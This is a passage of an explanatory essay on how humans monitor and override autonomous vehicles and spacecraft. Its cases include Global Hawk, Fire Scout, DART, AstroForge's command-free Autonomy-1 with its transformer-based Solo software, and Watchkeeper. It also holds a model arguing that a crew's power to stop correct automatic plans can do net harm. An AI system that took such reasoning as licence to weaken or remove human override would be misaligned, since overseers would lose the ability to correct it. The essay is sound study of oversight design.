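The board's president, Colonel James R. Heald, blamed "a combination of known software problems" between the core of the Air Force Mission Support System, which was the standard planning application, and a module specific to Global Hawk. His statement, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, is about how the excessive speed got into the plan. It therefore fits Williams's explanation better than the idea of misplaced take-off commands, although it does not mention waypoint altitudes. Drezner and Leonard may only have been describing how the drone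 moved.

The word "known" is harder to reconcile with Williams's conclusion that the developers had failed to anticipate the situation. Both could be true if the developers missed the problem when they wrote the software and somebody found it later. The people preparing the December flight could then have looked for it, if they had known about it. None of the accounts identifies who knew about the problem or explains why it was still there.

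According to Williams, the crew commanded the Global Hawk to begin taxiing without knowing what speed the plan contained. Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says* reports that the drone was "mistakenly commanded to taxi at 155 knots", which could suggest instead that somebody typed in the wrong speed that afternoon.

### Five chances to catch the error

The mission planners had the first chance to catch the error. The speed was in the plan once the software inserted it, but a Global Hawk plan could have hundreds of waypoints. It is unknown how prominently the planners' screens showed the speed for a ground leg, or whether the software gave any warning when it changed a speed.

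Validation was the next chance to catch the error. According to the accident board, as quoted in Williams's 2004 report, validation started 18 days before the flight and was allowed 10 days, including any corrections. Those 10 days had to cover the contingency plans as well as the intended flight. Suppose a plan had 200 waypoints, with two contingency routes from each. A reviewer working eight hours a day would have 12 minutes for each of the 400 routes and no time for the main one. A real plan may have had far fewer routes, because many waypoints can share one, but the number of branches still grows much faster than the number of flights that test them. The first normal flight exposes an error in the main route but not one in a contingency route, which can stay hidden until something else has already gone wrong.

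According to Drezner and Leonard, nobody had validated the taxi commands for this contingency. They do not say whether the validators skipped these commands on purpose, ran out of time or lacked the tools to check them. A simulation of the route before the flight, like those that Mars rover teams run, would have exposed the error if it had included the taxi to the parking area.

The crew's first opportunity to catch the faulty taxi speed came when the aircraft switched to the secondary plan. The avionics bay was at the wrong temperature and other aircraft were in the way, so the crew presumably focused on landing safely, which the plan allowed. The accounts don't indicate who or what selected the plan, or whether the crew could see that its taxi section was unvalidated. A label marking that section as unvalidated would have given them a reason to leave the drone on the runway after landing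 and have it towed.

The crew had a better opportunity to catch the error once the drone had stopped. It was waiting for a command, so this part of the plan was in effect in approval mode, and the crew could take as long as the runway could stay closed. But they approved the taxi without knowing the speed. The first of the safeguard's four links had failed, because the report did not show the error. In the 2004 report, Williams recommends that a crew commanding an aircraft to taxi be told the intended speed.

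The status reports were also hard to read. According to Williams, another analysis of Global Hawk, by the Air Force researcher Anthony Tvaryanas, found that the reports were coded in hexadecimal, a base-16 notation in which 155 is written as 9B, and did not show operators any trends. It is unclear whether the planned taxi speed appeared in the reports at all. Tvaryanas also suggested that operators did not monitor the automated planning software closely, and so were less aware of the situation and less able to deal with faults.

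The last chance to catch the error came when the drone began to accelerate. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the acceleration happened too fast for the drone's handlers to keep it on the runway. A normal taxi also begins with an acceleration, so the first few seconds would not have looked wrong. If the drone gained 2 metres per second every second (an invented figure), it would have passed 15 knots after about four seconds. If a controller had needed five more seconds to notice and send a stop command, the aircraft would have been moving at 35 knots by then. If the controller had taken 35 seconds in all, like the controller in the drone example, it would have been more than a kilometre down the runway. The accounts do not mention whether anyone tried to stop it.

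Comparing the drone's speed with the plan would not have revealed the error, since 155 knots was the planned speed. The controllers surely knew how fast a Global Hawk should taxi, but by the time the speed was obviously wrong, they had only seconds to react.

### Five plans at once

Drezner and Leonard call the accident a direct result of cumbersome mission planning combined with a faster pace of testing. Negotiations over a mission, its targets and its route could begin 270 days before the flight, according to the board report. Mission planners joined 90 days before the flight, and once the targets were final, they needed three to five weeks to write and validate the plan. The Air Force's planning system made this harder because it was not designed for such long missions.

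In the four weeks up to the accident, Global Hawk flew five times in support of military exercises, on 9, 13 and 17 November and on 3 and 6 December. If each flight needs a plan that takes four weeks to prepare, a team keeping up that pace has about five plans in progress at any time. This matches RAND's finding that staff were working on five or more planning exercises at once, although the 17 November flight repeated a failed one and could probably reuse much of its plan.

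Part of this workload fell on the 31st Test and Evaluation Squadron, an Air Force unit that represented the drone's future users. The original programme had not included the squadron, but it sometimes supplied half of the mission planning capacity and half of the operations capacity. It was overworked, and its members said after the accident that they had expected mission planning to break down. People often remember having foreseen an accident, so a written warning from beforehand would be stronger evidence. But the contractor's staff in San Diego and the government programme office in Dayton also knew that the tasks exceeded the resources. The test staff at Edwards worked extremely hard to keep up, in what Drezner and Leonard call a "can-do" spirit.

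The planning system was slow partly because the programme had chosen not to pay for one fit for sustained operations. The contractors knew when they bid that such a system would cost considerably more. The programme was meant to demonstrate that the drone was militarily useful, and at the time nobody had defined "useful" to include preparing flights quickly. The later test schedule, however, depended on quick preparation.

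Workload can explain why nobody checked the taxi commands, but it did not cause the 155-knot taxi speed in the plan. More time would have helped only if the validators had used it to check taxi speeds. The accident report's conclusions were more cautious than RAND's and listed the planning process, the pace and the shortage of trained people as contributing factors.

### What changed

The programme changed its procedures for validating mission plans, though Drezner and Leonard do not describe the new ones. It also stopped all flight tests until March 2000. The accident destroyed the programme's second electro-optical and infrared sensor. The first was lost in March 1999, when staff at another test range tested a self-destruct signal without knowing that a Global Hawk was flying within range, and triggered the drone's self-destruct. With both sensors lost, the demonstrations produced no representative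 electro-optical or infrared images.

The larger change came on 7 February 2000, when the Air Force Flight Test Center at Edwards took over responsibility for the tests from the contractor. It immediately rewrote the rules for Global Hawk flights. The centre had raised no safety concerns of this kind before the accident. Some participants told RAND that it might have prevented the accident if it had been in charge, because it knew the lessons of past programmes and would have gone more slowly. The military command that was trying out the drone in exercises complained of more bureaucracy and of having to define its missions more rigorously, but that rigour could have led someone to check the taxi commands before the accident.

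Contingency plans also caused trouble on later versions of the aircraft. In 2018 a cracked oil line shut down a Global Hawk's engine, and the pilot glided the aircraft towards Rota in Spain for almost an hour before it crashed. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the approved mission plan had too few emergency airfields. In this case the branches were missing, and anyone who compared the airfields in the plan with the distance the aircraft could glide could have seen the shortage before take-off.

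Three years later, a control workstation froze and another Global Hawk began flying home on a preprogrammed route near Grand Forks, North Dakota. Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Accident Investigation Report Released* explains that it did not descend as planned because the pilot had not cut the link from the ground station before the drone reached the start of its approach. It crashed in a field. Because the contingency plan required a person to act at the right moment, somebody had to check that the crew knew their part and could do it in time, as well as validate the route.

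### Fire Scout: landed at 498 feet

The Global Hawk that ran off the runway had an accurate position estimate but followed a bad plan. Eleven months later, on 4 November 2000, a Fire Scout helicopter drone crashed because its automation had a false estimate of its altitude. Northrop Grumman was developing the Fire Scout for the US Navy. The drone had been in the air for 26 minutes and was hovering at 500 feet before a planned landing.

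Its radar altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground, gave a reading of 2 feet. Williams describes what followed:

1. The drone received the command to land.
2. It descended 2 feet. The true altitude was now 498 feet and the estimate was zero.
3. The guidance and control system treated zero as a landing and shut down the engine, as its designers had intended it to do on the ground.
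4. The drone quickly lost height and crashed.

Each of these steps would have been right if the altitude had been correct, so checking them against the plan would not have exposed the error.

The ground crew's chance to catch the error came before the command to land. A reading of 2 feet from an aircraft hovering at 500 feet is obviously wrong to anyone who can see both the reading and the aircraft, or who has a second measure of altitude on the same screen. It is unclear what the crew could see, or how long the reading had been wrong. Once the engine stopped, they could do very little. An object dropped from 498 feet hits the ground in less than six seconds. A freewheeling rotor can slow a helicopter's fall, but somebody has to control the descent.

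Investigators traced the false reading to the altimeter's antennas, which company technicians in San Diego had damaged before installing them. A Northrop Grumman vice president told Flight International that the damage was "hardly noticeable". The accident board concluded that the duplicate flight-control electronics required on production aircraft would have prevented the crash. A second altimeter reading of about 500 feet would have shown that one reading was wrong, and a drone that is hovering safely can wait while people work out which. But the readings would have to come from separate antennas, because two sets of electronics connected to the same damaged pair could both have reported 2 feet.

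## DART and Autonomy-1: spacecraft that report but take no commands

Until the Fire Scout received the command to land, its crew could have left it hovering. The people watching NASA's DART spacecraft had no such choice, because it sent telemetry but could not receive commands. DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) was meant to meet another satellite in orbit without help from the ground. (A later NASA mission of the same name deliberately hit an asteroid.) Less than 11 hours after its launch on 15 April 2005, DART collided with the satellite. AstroForge, a Californian asteroid-mining company, plans an early 2027 launch for another spacecraft that takes no commands.

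DART was deliberately designed without a command link. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, a public summary of the accident board's findings, this suited the mission's aim of demonstrating autonomy.

### DART: a reset every three minutes

The target was MUBLCOM, an ageing communications satellite that still worked. DART was to approach it in stages and manoeuvre around it during a 24-hour mission. DART navigated at a distance with GPS receivers on both spacecraft, and was to switch at close range to a sensor that bounced laser light off reflectors on MUBLCOM.

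The navigation software kept an estimate of DART's position and velocity and compared it with the sensor readings. The error developed like this:

1. The estimated and measured positions drifted too far apart. The software discarded its estimate and started a new one from the main GPS receiver's readings, as its designers had intended.
2. The receiver's velocity reading was off by about 0.6 metres per second, so the new estimate started with a wrong velocity.
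3. The wrong velocity pulled the estimated position away from the measured one.
4. The software gave the measurements too little weight to stop the drift.
5. After about three minutes the difference reached the limit again, and the software went back to the start of the cycle.

Engineers call the weight given to a measurement the gain. Take a simple filter that updates once a second. Each second, a velocity error pushes the estimated position *b* metres away from the measured one, and the filter then closes a fraction *K* of the gap. The gap stops growing when the correction equals the push, so that *K* × gap = *b*, or

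gap = *b* ÷ *K*

With *b* = 0.6 metres and a gain of 0.1, the gap levels off at 6 metres, but with a gain of 0.005 it grows towards 120 metres. If the software resets when the gap reaches 70 metres, the reset comes after just under three minutes, and the software starts again with the same wrong velocity. The gains and the 70-metre limit are invented, and a real filter would also correct its velocity, but DART's software kept repeating a cycle of this kind. The board found that an earlier, higher gain setting would have broken the cycle.

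DART steered by firing its thrusters continually instead of making a few planned corrections, so it kept burning fuel on errors that existed only in its estimate. Its fuel-tracking software also overestimated consumption and reported the tank nearly empty when about 30% was left. The remaining fuel would have lasted only minutes more, not long enough to finish the mission.

### A collision the ground did not see

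At first, the laser sensor supplied only the direction to MUBLCOM. It would also supply the distance once DART flew through an imaginary sphere with a radius of 6.3 metres, 200 metres behind the satellite. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 metres, so the sensor never supplied the distance. DART now had increasingly accurate directions to MUBLCOM but a badly wrong distance, which made it more likely to hit the satellite than if both had been poor.

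The collision-avoidance software activated 83 seconds before the impact, but it used the same navigation data as the steering. When they collided, DART was approaching MUBLCOM at 1.5 metres per second, while its software calculated that DART was 130 metres away and retreating at 0.3 metres per second.

The ground crew noticed a navigation irregularity while DART was still about 40 km behind MUBLCOM. When DART left that orbit to begin its close approach, they saw that it was using far more fuel than expected and that the mission would probably end early. They did not know about the collision when it happened. A display of DART's own estimate would have shown it at a safe distance and moving away, just as the laptop in the drone example showed the aircraft exactly on course.

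The controllers therefore knew something was wrong, but not that a collision was coming. The last of the four probabilities in the chain was zero, so closer monitoring could not have raised the chance of stopping DART.

With a command link, controllers might have had up to three hours to intervene. Ground stations can contact a satellite in such a low orbit for only minutes at a time. Even so, a single command to leave early would probably have prevented the collision, since the departure manoeuvre worked when DART made it. Rescuing the mission would have been much harder, because controllers would have had to trace the resets to their causes and change the gain in flight. The board needed simulations and test data to work out what had happened.

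### What the investigators blamed

"There was not one single cause," the board's chairman, Scott Croomes, told reporters, according to SpaceNews. The velocity error was a known bug that the team had never fixed. A poorly documented change to the reset logic had made the software use the receiver's velocity reading, but most of the team believed that the software ignored it. The people testing the receiver therefore saw no need to correct the reading, and the simulator modelled a receiver that measured velocity perfectly. The receiver met its specification, which allowed errors of up to 2 metres per second, but the navigation software could not handle an error a third that size.

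The low gain came from a late change. Engineers added a missing unit conversion to a simulation, then lowered the gain to improve the simulated approach. Because launch was close, they did not test the new setting properly on the flight hardware and software. NASA concludes that adequate tests would have revealed the problem.

The board attributed these errors to inexperience, rejected expert advice, weak reviews and a budget set for a high-risk experiment. DART had since become a prominent part of NASA's exploration plans, and its cost had risen from a proposed $47 million to $110 million. The board recommended that NASA check simulations as rigorously as flight software and study what happens when a part works badly, not only when it fails completely. It also wanted NASA to limit the loosely specified type of contract used for DART to buying the initial concept for such missions. NASA headquarters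 disagreed and thought that type of contract could work with proper review.

The public summary recommends that spacecraft making an autonomous rendezvous carry collision-avoidance sensors completely independent of their main navigation sensors. It does not recommend a command link for future missions. In the last 83 seconds, an independent sensor would have been more useful than a command link, because it could have measured the true distance and triggered an escape without waiting for ground controllers. However, the sensor would not have ended the resets or saved fuel.

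DART met none of its 14 objectives for close manoeuvres. The collision pushed MUBLCOM into a slightly higher orbit, and it resumed work after an automatic reset. DART stayed in orbit as debris until it re-entered the atmosphere over the South Pacific in May 2016.

### Odin and the shortage of antennas

AstroForge's first argument for flying without commands is that they are difficult to send. Clubic's *Un vaisseau spatial piloté par une IA* quotes the company's complaints that deep-space missions have limited communications, expensive ground stations and a need for specialist teams. The company argues that this way of operating becomes harder to sustain as the number of spacecraft grows. Clubic's example of the traditional approach is OSIRIS-REx, a NASA asteroid mission for which about 100 operators worked in eight-hour shifts.

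AstroForge had run into the first of these problems with Odin, a small probe built in less than ten months for about $3.5 million and launched on 26 February 2025. *Odin't*, Snowden's account of the flight for the company, describes trouble at nearly every ground station. The main one, in Australia, had technical faults during the first hours. Another was transmitting with the wrong polarisation, and a third had the wrong pointing coordinates. Missions also competed for time on the large dishes, and losing an hour could mean that Odin was 10 or 15 degrees lower in the sky when AstroForge's turn came.

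Even a working dish could easily miss the spacecraft. AstroForge's *Earning the Learnings*, written soon after the launch, gives the dish's beam width as about 0.3 degrees and Odin's distance at the time as some 100,000 km. At that distance the beam is roughly 520 km across, so a modest error in the predicted position would leave Odin outside it. Staff searched in a spiral up to 1 degree from the expected direction without finding it. An amateur radio operator with a large dish in Germany was the first to pick up a signal.

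Odin's design made the company more dependent on commands. Its power amplifier was off by default, so the team had to get a command through before Odin could transmit at full strength. Snowden writes that the team managed this at one point, but later tried for more than 18 hours a day and saw no sign that Odin was receiving anything.

Better contact might not have saved the probe. According to Snowden, the leading theory was that the solar panels had not deployed fully, and by June 2026 the space news site Payload was attributing the loss to this failure. In response to the loss, the company also plans to have its future spacecraft transmit a beacon automatically as soon as they start up, a change that doesn't require giving up commands.

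### Autonomy-1's one-way link

After Autonomy-1 separates from its rocket, it is to send telemetry and scientific data to Earth but receive nothing. It will carry COMPASS, a NASA instrument for studying the solar wind. AstroForge built Solo, the software in charge, around a transformer, the kind of neural network used in chatbots. Solo runs on top of the company's conventional flight software, which is based on fixed rules and the laws of physics. According to Clubic, Solo monitors about 2,500 sensors. N+'s *Compañía de Minería Espacial Lanzará su Primera Misión Autónoma en 2027* quotes a company statement that describes Solo's task as tracking the spacecraft's condition over time, detecting abnormal behaviour, choosing a response and coordinating the systems that carry it out.

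Matthew Gialich, the company's chief executive, calls it the first mission to be completed after separation "without a single command from the ground". DART received no commands either, so the claim holds only if DART's mission does not count as completed.

A year earlier, in *Flight Software at AstroForge*, Gialich listed "clear and actionable information to operators" among the things that make flight software successful. Autonomy-1 can send operators equally clear information, but they will have no way to command the spacecraft in response.

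The one-way link will save only part of the cost of antennas, because the company still needs dishes to receive the data. But it removes the urgency of keeping contact, because the spacecraft does not need a reply. If a ground station fails for a day, people may lose data or get it late.

Autonomy-1 had not flown by early December 2026. Its launch is planned for early 2027 (Wall 2026, *Without a single command from the ground*). This will be the first flight of Autonomy-1's rocket, Stoke Space's Nova, so the mission could fail before Solo makes any decision.

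### What a rarely usable link is worth

The value of a command link depends on how fast faults cause damage. Suppose a company can afford one hour of antenna time a day. If a fault starts at a random moment and ruins the spacecraft within two hours, the chance that the contact overlaps with those two hours is 3/24, or about 13%. Even if it does, controllers still have to understand the fault and send the right command. If the fault takes three days to ruin the spacecraft, they get at least three contacts and can work on the problem in between.

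Distance matters less here than for a Mars rover. DeepSpace-2, the company's next probe, should stay in contact out to 20 million km, according to AstroForge's mission page, *DeepSpace-2*. A radio signal covers that distance in 67 seconds. For a fault that develops over hours, waiting for a free antenna causes more of the delay, and spending more can shorten that wait.

Lunar Trailblazer, a NASA probe launched on the same rocket as Odin, was lost even though it had a command link. Michigan Public's *NASA lost a lunar spacecraft one day after launch* (2026) reports that an error in the pointing software turned its solar panels away from the Sun. The Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board's *LTB Anomaly Review Board DPMC Briefing* (2025) attributes the loss to this error together with many mistaken actions by the onboard fault-handling software. The board found that any one of the anomalies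 might have been recoverable with enough time, but that the combination was too much. Given that time, controllers could have corrected a single mistake by the fault-handling software.

A working command link also carries risks. Controllers can send a wrong command or stop a correct plan, and attackers may try to send commands. On Deep Space 1, though, the link let the team halt the stalled software and try again.

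AstroForge could demonstrate autonomy while keeping a receiver on board, as long as it didn't use it. A log of every transmission could show critics whether the team had stepped in when a serious problem arose. A receiver that accepted only one command, to enter a safe state, would leave little room for meddling and still let people stop a slow failure. The argument for removing the receiver is mostly about cost and simplicity, and it is stronger for a cheap probe than for a spacecraft that approaches someone else's satellite.

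Controllers who can only watch a spacecraft can still warn other satellite operators, and engineers can use the telemetry to correct the software before the next flight. Investigators needed DART's telemetry because both spacecraft were still in orbit, where nobody could examine them. AstroForge intends to fly often, so it may learn more this way than NASA did from a one-time project. But controllers who cannot send commands cannot be counted as a safeguard in a safety case for the spacecraft in flight.

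### Solo in shadow mode

Before Autonomy-1, AstroForge plans to run Solo in shadow mode on DeepSpace-2, with engineers in control of the spacecraft. The test can show how often Solo raises false alarms and whether it misses problems that the engineers find. It also runs the software on real flight hardware and sensors. If DART's navigation software had run this way on an earlier flight with the same receiver, the resets would probably have appeared, because they came from a biased reading that the simulator left out.

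A shadow-mode test would not have shown the wasted fuel or the missed sphere. Both happened because the thrusters fired based on the wrong estimate, and a program in shadow mode does not control the thrusters.

Suppose a battery on DeepSpace-2 begins to overheat. Solo proposes switching off a transmitter, but the engineers turn the spacecraft to shade the battery, and it cools. They don't learn whether Solo's remedy would have worked, or whether it would have cut off the telemetry they needed. Solo's later data also come from the turned spacecraft, not from one with its transmitter off. Its next proposal may be sensible, but that is little evidence of how Solo would have dealt with the results of the first. A chain of bad responses like Lunar Trailblazer's cannot develop if the engineers don't carry out the first one.

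Engineers can continue Solo's version in a simulator, but the result depends on the simulator's accuracy, and DART's simulator gave the wrong answer. Agreement between Solo and the engineers can also mislead, because engineers who see Solo's proposal before deciding may agree with it out of automation bias. They should therefore record their own decision first.

An uneventful flight would also give controllers few anomalies by which to judge the system. A system that mishandled one anomaly in four would still have about a 6% chance of handling ten in a row correctly.

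According to the US Air Force's research laboratory, AFRL (2026), a neural network controlled a small satellite's orientation within a single orbit while two safety systems ran in shadow mode. One was a watchdog for situations outside the network's verified range, and the other was a guardrail for safety limits. Only the network's decisions affected the satellite, so engineers could see when a safety system would have stepped in but not whether the satellite would have survived the handover.

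In Orbit Aerospace, a Californian start-up, also plans to begin in shadow mode, on a flight in early 2027. The Vanguard USA's *In Orbit Aerospace pivots to onboard spacecraft autonomy* explains that the company first developed its software for re-entry, when hot plasma around the vehicle can cut off communications. The consequences that shadow mode doesn't test matter most during such a blackout, because nobody can intervene.

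AstroForge may have little time to learn from DeepSpace-2 before Autonomy-1 leaves. It scheduled DeepSpace-2 to launch in the last quarter of 2026 with IM-3, a Moon mission by Intuitive Machines. Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026) shows that IM-3 had not yet launched in mid-November. DeepSpace-2 is due to reach an asteroid about a year after launch according to the mission page, or three to nine months after launch according to the magazine Aerospace America. On either schedule, if Autonomy-1 leaves on time, Solo will take control of it before DeepSpace-2's shadow test reaches the asteroid.

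## Watchkeeper, 2018: a crew stops an automatic go-around

On 13 June 2018 a British Army drone aborted its own landing in west Wales and began to climb for another attempt, a manoeuvre called a go-around. Its crew intervened four seconds later and cut the engine, and the drone hit a tree. The accident is a case of false rejection because the crew stopped software that was flying the aircraft to safety, unlike the Fire Scout crash, in which the software shut down the engine in mid-air.

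WK050 was a Watchkeeper, a surveillance drone that the French company Thales derived from an Israeli model. The Register's *Two drones, two crashes in two months* (2017) explains that crews pick waypoints on a map and the computer flies the aircraft. Crews have no stick or rudder, and the computer also handles take-off and landing. WK050 was on a "captaincy development" flight from West Wales Airport at Aberporth, presumably to train someone to lead a crew.

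The armed forces' accident investigators ran a non-statutory inquiry. The Defence Safety Authority's *DSA 01.4 Investigations* describes their work as independent and free of blame, so they are not judging anyone's conduct when they name a cause. The Ministry of Defence (2019) released their report after a freedom of information request, but removed some of it, including technical details the manufacturer considered commercially sensitive.

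### Four seconds

The sequence of events below combines the summary in the Defence Safety Authority's *Annual Assurance Report April 2018 to March 2019* (2019) with passages of the inquiry report quoted in BBC News' *MoD drone crashed into tree near Aberporth, report reveals*.

1. The drone touched down beyond its planned landing point and veered to the right.
2. The computer did not register the touchdown.
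3. As the drone neared the end of the runway, the computer aborted the landing. The engine powered up and the drone climbed away.
4. Four seconds after the go-around began, the crew intervened to abort the landing themselves.
5. At a height of 40 feet (12 metres), the pilot cut the engine.
6. The drone glided over a road and hit a tree about 900 metres beyond the landing point.

The go-around was working, with the drone climbing at an average of 10 feet per second (600 feet per minute), assuming the pilot cut the engine at the four-second mark. The investigators found the aircraft fully serviceable and concluded that it would have completed the manoeuvre if the crew had done nothing. The crew could then have ordered another approach. In their report, the investigators named "the pressing of the engine cut" as the cause of the accident.

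Nobody could have reversed that decision in time. If a drone glides 15 metres forward for each metre it drops, it would cover 180 metres from that height, and at 30 metres per second it would reach the ground in six seconds. (The glide ratio and speed are invented.) Nobody was hurt, but the drone came down less than a mile from a school where pupils were holding a sports day.

### How the computer decides it has landed

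Many aircraft have a switch in the landing gear that closes when the wheels take the aircraft's weight, but Watchkeeper does not. Thales told the inquiry into an earlier crash that the army wanted to use rough landing strips, which would probably break such a switch, according to The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016). The software therefore has to infer from other readings whether the drone is on the ground.

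It can register a touchdown while the drone is still flying, or fail to register one that has happened. Watchkeepers have crashed after each of these errors.

| Drone | Actual position | What the computer registered | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| WK031, 2014 | In the air | Touchdown | Switched off the automatic aborts before landing |
| WK006, 2015 | In the air | Touchdown | Used an override after two failed landings |
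| WK050, 2018 | On the runway | No touchdown | Cut the engine during the go-around |

The 2014 crew were worried that the laser altimeter would misread a wet runway and set off a needless abort. FlightGlobal reported that they selected a mode that overrode every automatic abort, and that in turbulent air the computer then registered a touchdown that had not happened. In 2015 the software began its post-landing actions in flight. The inquiry into that flight found that the software's logic was a causal factor. It also noted that when the computer started using the laser altimeter, it did not compare the readings with the height from GPS or air pressure.

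A stricter test for ground contact would reduce false detections of touchdown, but the computer would miss more real touchdowns. That can be a sensible trade-off, because a false detection can shut down the engine in flight, whereas a missed touchdown leads to a go-around, which is safe as long as the aircraft has enough power and room to climb. The Defence Safety Authority's summary does not describe the test that WK050 used, so it is unclear whether Thales had tightened it after the earlier crashes.

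WK050's go-around was therefore a good plan based on a false estimate. The computer had not detected the touchdown, but the drone had landed late and off line and was running out of runway, and climbing away took it out of danger. A controller who knew only that the computer was wrong about the touchdown might reasonably have distrusted everything it did next. To judge the plan, the controller would have had to check separately whether the drone could climb safely from where it was.

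### What the crew may have believed

According to the inquiry, the crew "had lost Situational Awareness", meaning they no longer correctly understood what the aircraft was doing and what it would do next. The authority's summary does not describe the crew's screens or camera picture, how they divided their duties, or what they thought was happening when the pilot cut the engine.

Several mistaken beliefs could have led the crew to cut the engine, and each would have needed a different correction. If they thought the drone was still on the ground, they would have believed it was speeding up towards the end of the runway, and cutting the engine would have been the right response. A rising height reading would have shown them their mistake. If they knew the drone was in the air but thought it was out of control, the height would have helped them little, because they needed to know that the climb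 was deliberate.

A single line on the screen, such as "Automatic go-around, climbing, 40 ft", could have covered both cases. It gives the current plan as well as a measurement. The plan matters more because the crew had to decide whether the next few seconds would be safe, and height and speed describe only the present. If the screen did carry such a line, the crew either didn't read it or didn't believe it. Four seconds is a short time to do both, especially if they were looking at a camera picture or discussing the bad landing.

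The crew had real evidence of trouble, because the drone had landed late and veered. False rejections are probably most common when something has visibly gone wrong and the automation is already correcting it. To someone who has just noticed the problem, the correction can look like another fault. The Deep Space 1 team also saw its planner behave strangely, but could let it run because the spacecraft was not about to crash.

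The summary describes the crew as choosing to abort the landing manually, but the drone had already aborted it automatically. A go-around and an engine cut both end a landing attempt, but a go-around needs engine power. Once the drone was off the ground, cutting the engine meant it could not complete the go-around.

### Training, simulators and complexity

The inquiry made 13 safety recommendations, which the authority's summary does not list. The Ministry of Defence told the BBC it was considering all of them and had taken action on the problems. Thales said it had already dealt with the vast majority.

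The inquiries into two Watchkeeper crashes in 2017 give some idea of what crews faced. In *UK safety watchdog highlights Watchkeeper UAV shortfalls*, Ripley quotes the authority's former head, Lieutenant General Richard Felton, criticising Thales and the ministry for "providing a disproportionate level of complexity to those who fly Watchkeeper". Felton also thought they made too little use of simulation and did not fully understand how the aircraft worked. He saw themes common to those crashes and a third, evidently WK050's, although the article dates it to 2017.

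Inadequate training contributed to the second of the 2017 crashes, according to Morning Star's *IT glitch caused fourth army drone crash near Welsh village, report finds*. The authority's remarks on that crash covered the need for a realistic simulator, crew selection and the amount of information crews had to handle. But both 2017 accidents began with a technical problem, one with ice in an airspeed sensor and the other with a computer failure. WK050 had no such problem, so these findings don't automatically apply to its crew.

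The point about simulators fits the accident well. An automatic go-around after a touchdown that the computer missed must be rare, so a crew could train for years without seeing one. In a simulator they could see ten in an afternoon, learn how the first seconds look on their screens, and practise leaving the engine alone. They would also need to practise on go-arounds that go wrong, or they would learn to wait every time.

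In the same annual report, the authority warns that avoidable mistakes by highly competent people may now pose a risk comparable to a lack of skill or experience. It calls this complacency, but does not connect the warning with WK050. Complacency in the sense of too little checking poorly describes this accident, because the crew acted within four seconds and the drone would have survived if they had reacted more slowly.

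### When stopping plans does more harm than good

A crew that can stop a plan prevents some harm and causes some. The balance depends on five quantities:

- *p*, the share of automatic plans that are wrong
- *q*, the chance that the crew stops a wrong plan
- *f*, the chance that the crew stops a correct plan
- *B*, the harm prevented by stopping a wrong plan
- *C*, the harm caused by stopping a correct plan

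The average benefit per plan is

*p* × *q* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C*

This example uses invented figures for 10,000 automatic go-arounds and measures harm in lost drones. A wrong go-around that nobody stops does as much harm as losing 20 drones, because the aircraft may come down on people. Cutting the engine to stop a go-around destroys one drone, whether the plan was right or wrong. Stopping a wrong plan therefore prevents a net harm of 19 drones, and stopping a correct one causes a harm of 1. The crew stops 60% of wrong plans and 0.5% of correct ones.

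| Share of plans that are wrong | Wrong plans stopped | Correct plans stopped | Harm prevented | Harm caused | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 60 | 50 | 1,140 | 50 | +1,090 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 | 50 | 114 | 50 | +64 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6 | 50 | 11 | 50 | −39 |

The crew is equally skilled in every row. As the automation improves, the crew has fewer wrong plans to stop but still stops about 50 correct ones. In the middle row, the crew still does more good than harm, but only because a missed error is much worse than a lost drone. If a wrong go-around led only to the loss of the drone, an engine cut would save nothing, and the crew would do net harm in every row.

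Setting the benefit to zero gives the break-even point:

*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) = (*f* × *C*) ÷ (*q* × *B*)

With these figures, if fewer than about one plan in 2,300 is wrong, the operator would do better to remove this crew's ability to cut the engine, or to have them use it less readily.

A gentler command would change the break-even point far more than a more perceptive crew would. Suppose the crew could order the drone to climb and circle, using fuel and time worth a hundredth of a drone, and that this worked as well against wrong plans as an engine cut. The break-even point would then move to about one wrong plan in 240,000. WK050 was already doing something close to this.

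### The case for keeping the engine cut

A gentle command works only if the drone responds to it. In July 2019 the pilot of an Alauda Airspeeder, a prototype drone, lost control of it during a demonstration at Goodwood in southern England and pressed the kill switch, which had no effect. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited Representative to UK AAIB into the loss of control* describes how the drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where flights wait to land at Gatwick Airport. It crashed about 40 metres from houses when its battery ran out. A working engine cut could have ended the flight within seconds, which would have been worth losing the prototype.

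But the control can also do harm when nobody has decided to use it. In 2020 a police drone fell about 70 feet into a pond in Crawley after its pilot, who had six hours of flying experience, operated the emergency cut-out by accident, according to the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) report *Aeryon SkyRanger R60 (UAS, registration n/a)*. In 2025 another drone shut down in flight on its way to a site beside a hospital in Coventry. The AAIB traced this to a software bug together with a safety pilot's controller that had stayed in the "disarm" position since take-off. Neither was a false rejection, because nobody had judged a plan to be wrong, but a safety case has to include the risk of such losses.

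The calculation also depends on how often the plans are wrong. The crew of WK050 were judging a go-around that followed a visibly failed landing, not an average one. Suppose that one in 20 such go-arounds is a mistake, and that a nervous crew stops 60% of the wrong ones and 20% of the correct ones. In 1,000 cases, they would stop 30 wrong plans and 190 correct ones. With the same harms as before, they would prevent harm equivalent to losing 570 drones and cause harm equivalent to losing 190, so even this crew would do more good than harm. If a clearer display led them to stop only 2% of correct plans, they would needlessly destroy 19 drones instead of 190 and still prevent the same amount of harm.

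The accident isn't enough to calculate the real value of *f*. That would require a count of the automatic go-arounds that Watchkeeper crews didn't interrupt, most of which presumably ended in a normal landing and no inquiry. There may be just as little record of wrong plans that crews corrected with a gentle command. Experiments can measure both rates because the researchers decide in advance which plans will be wrong.

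## Airline pilots and dispatchers judging computer-made reroutes

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) describes how 30 airline pilots used a planning computer that proposed a poor route in one of four test cases. Ten of the pilots saw the proposal as soon as the case began, and four of them accepted it. Another ten had to draw their own routes, and one of them drew much the same poor route.

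The pilots worked in approval mode, because the route changed only if they chose a new one. They had the weather data available and about 90 minutes for the four cases, so they could not miss the error by looking away or because of a slow radio link. The experiment therefore tests almost only the third link in the chain, which is whether a person who looks at a wrong plan recognises it.

### Three versions of one planning tool

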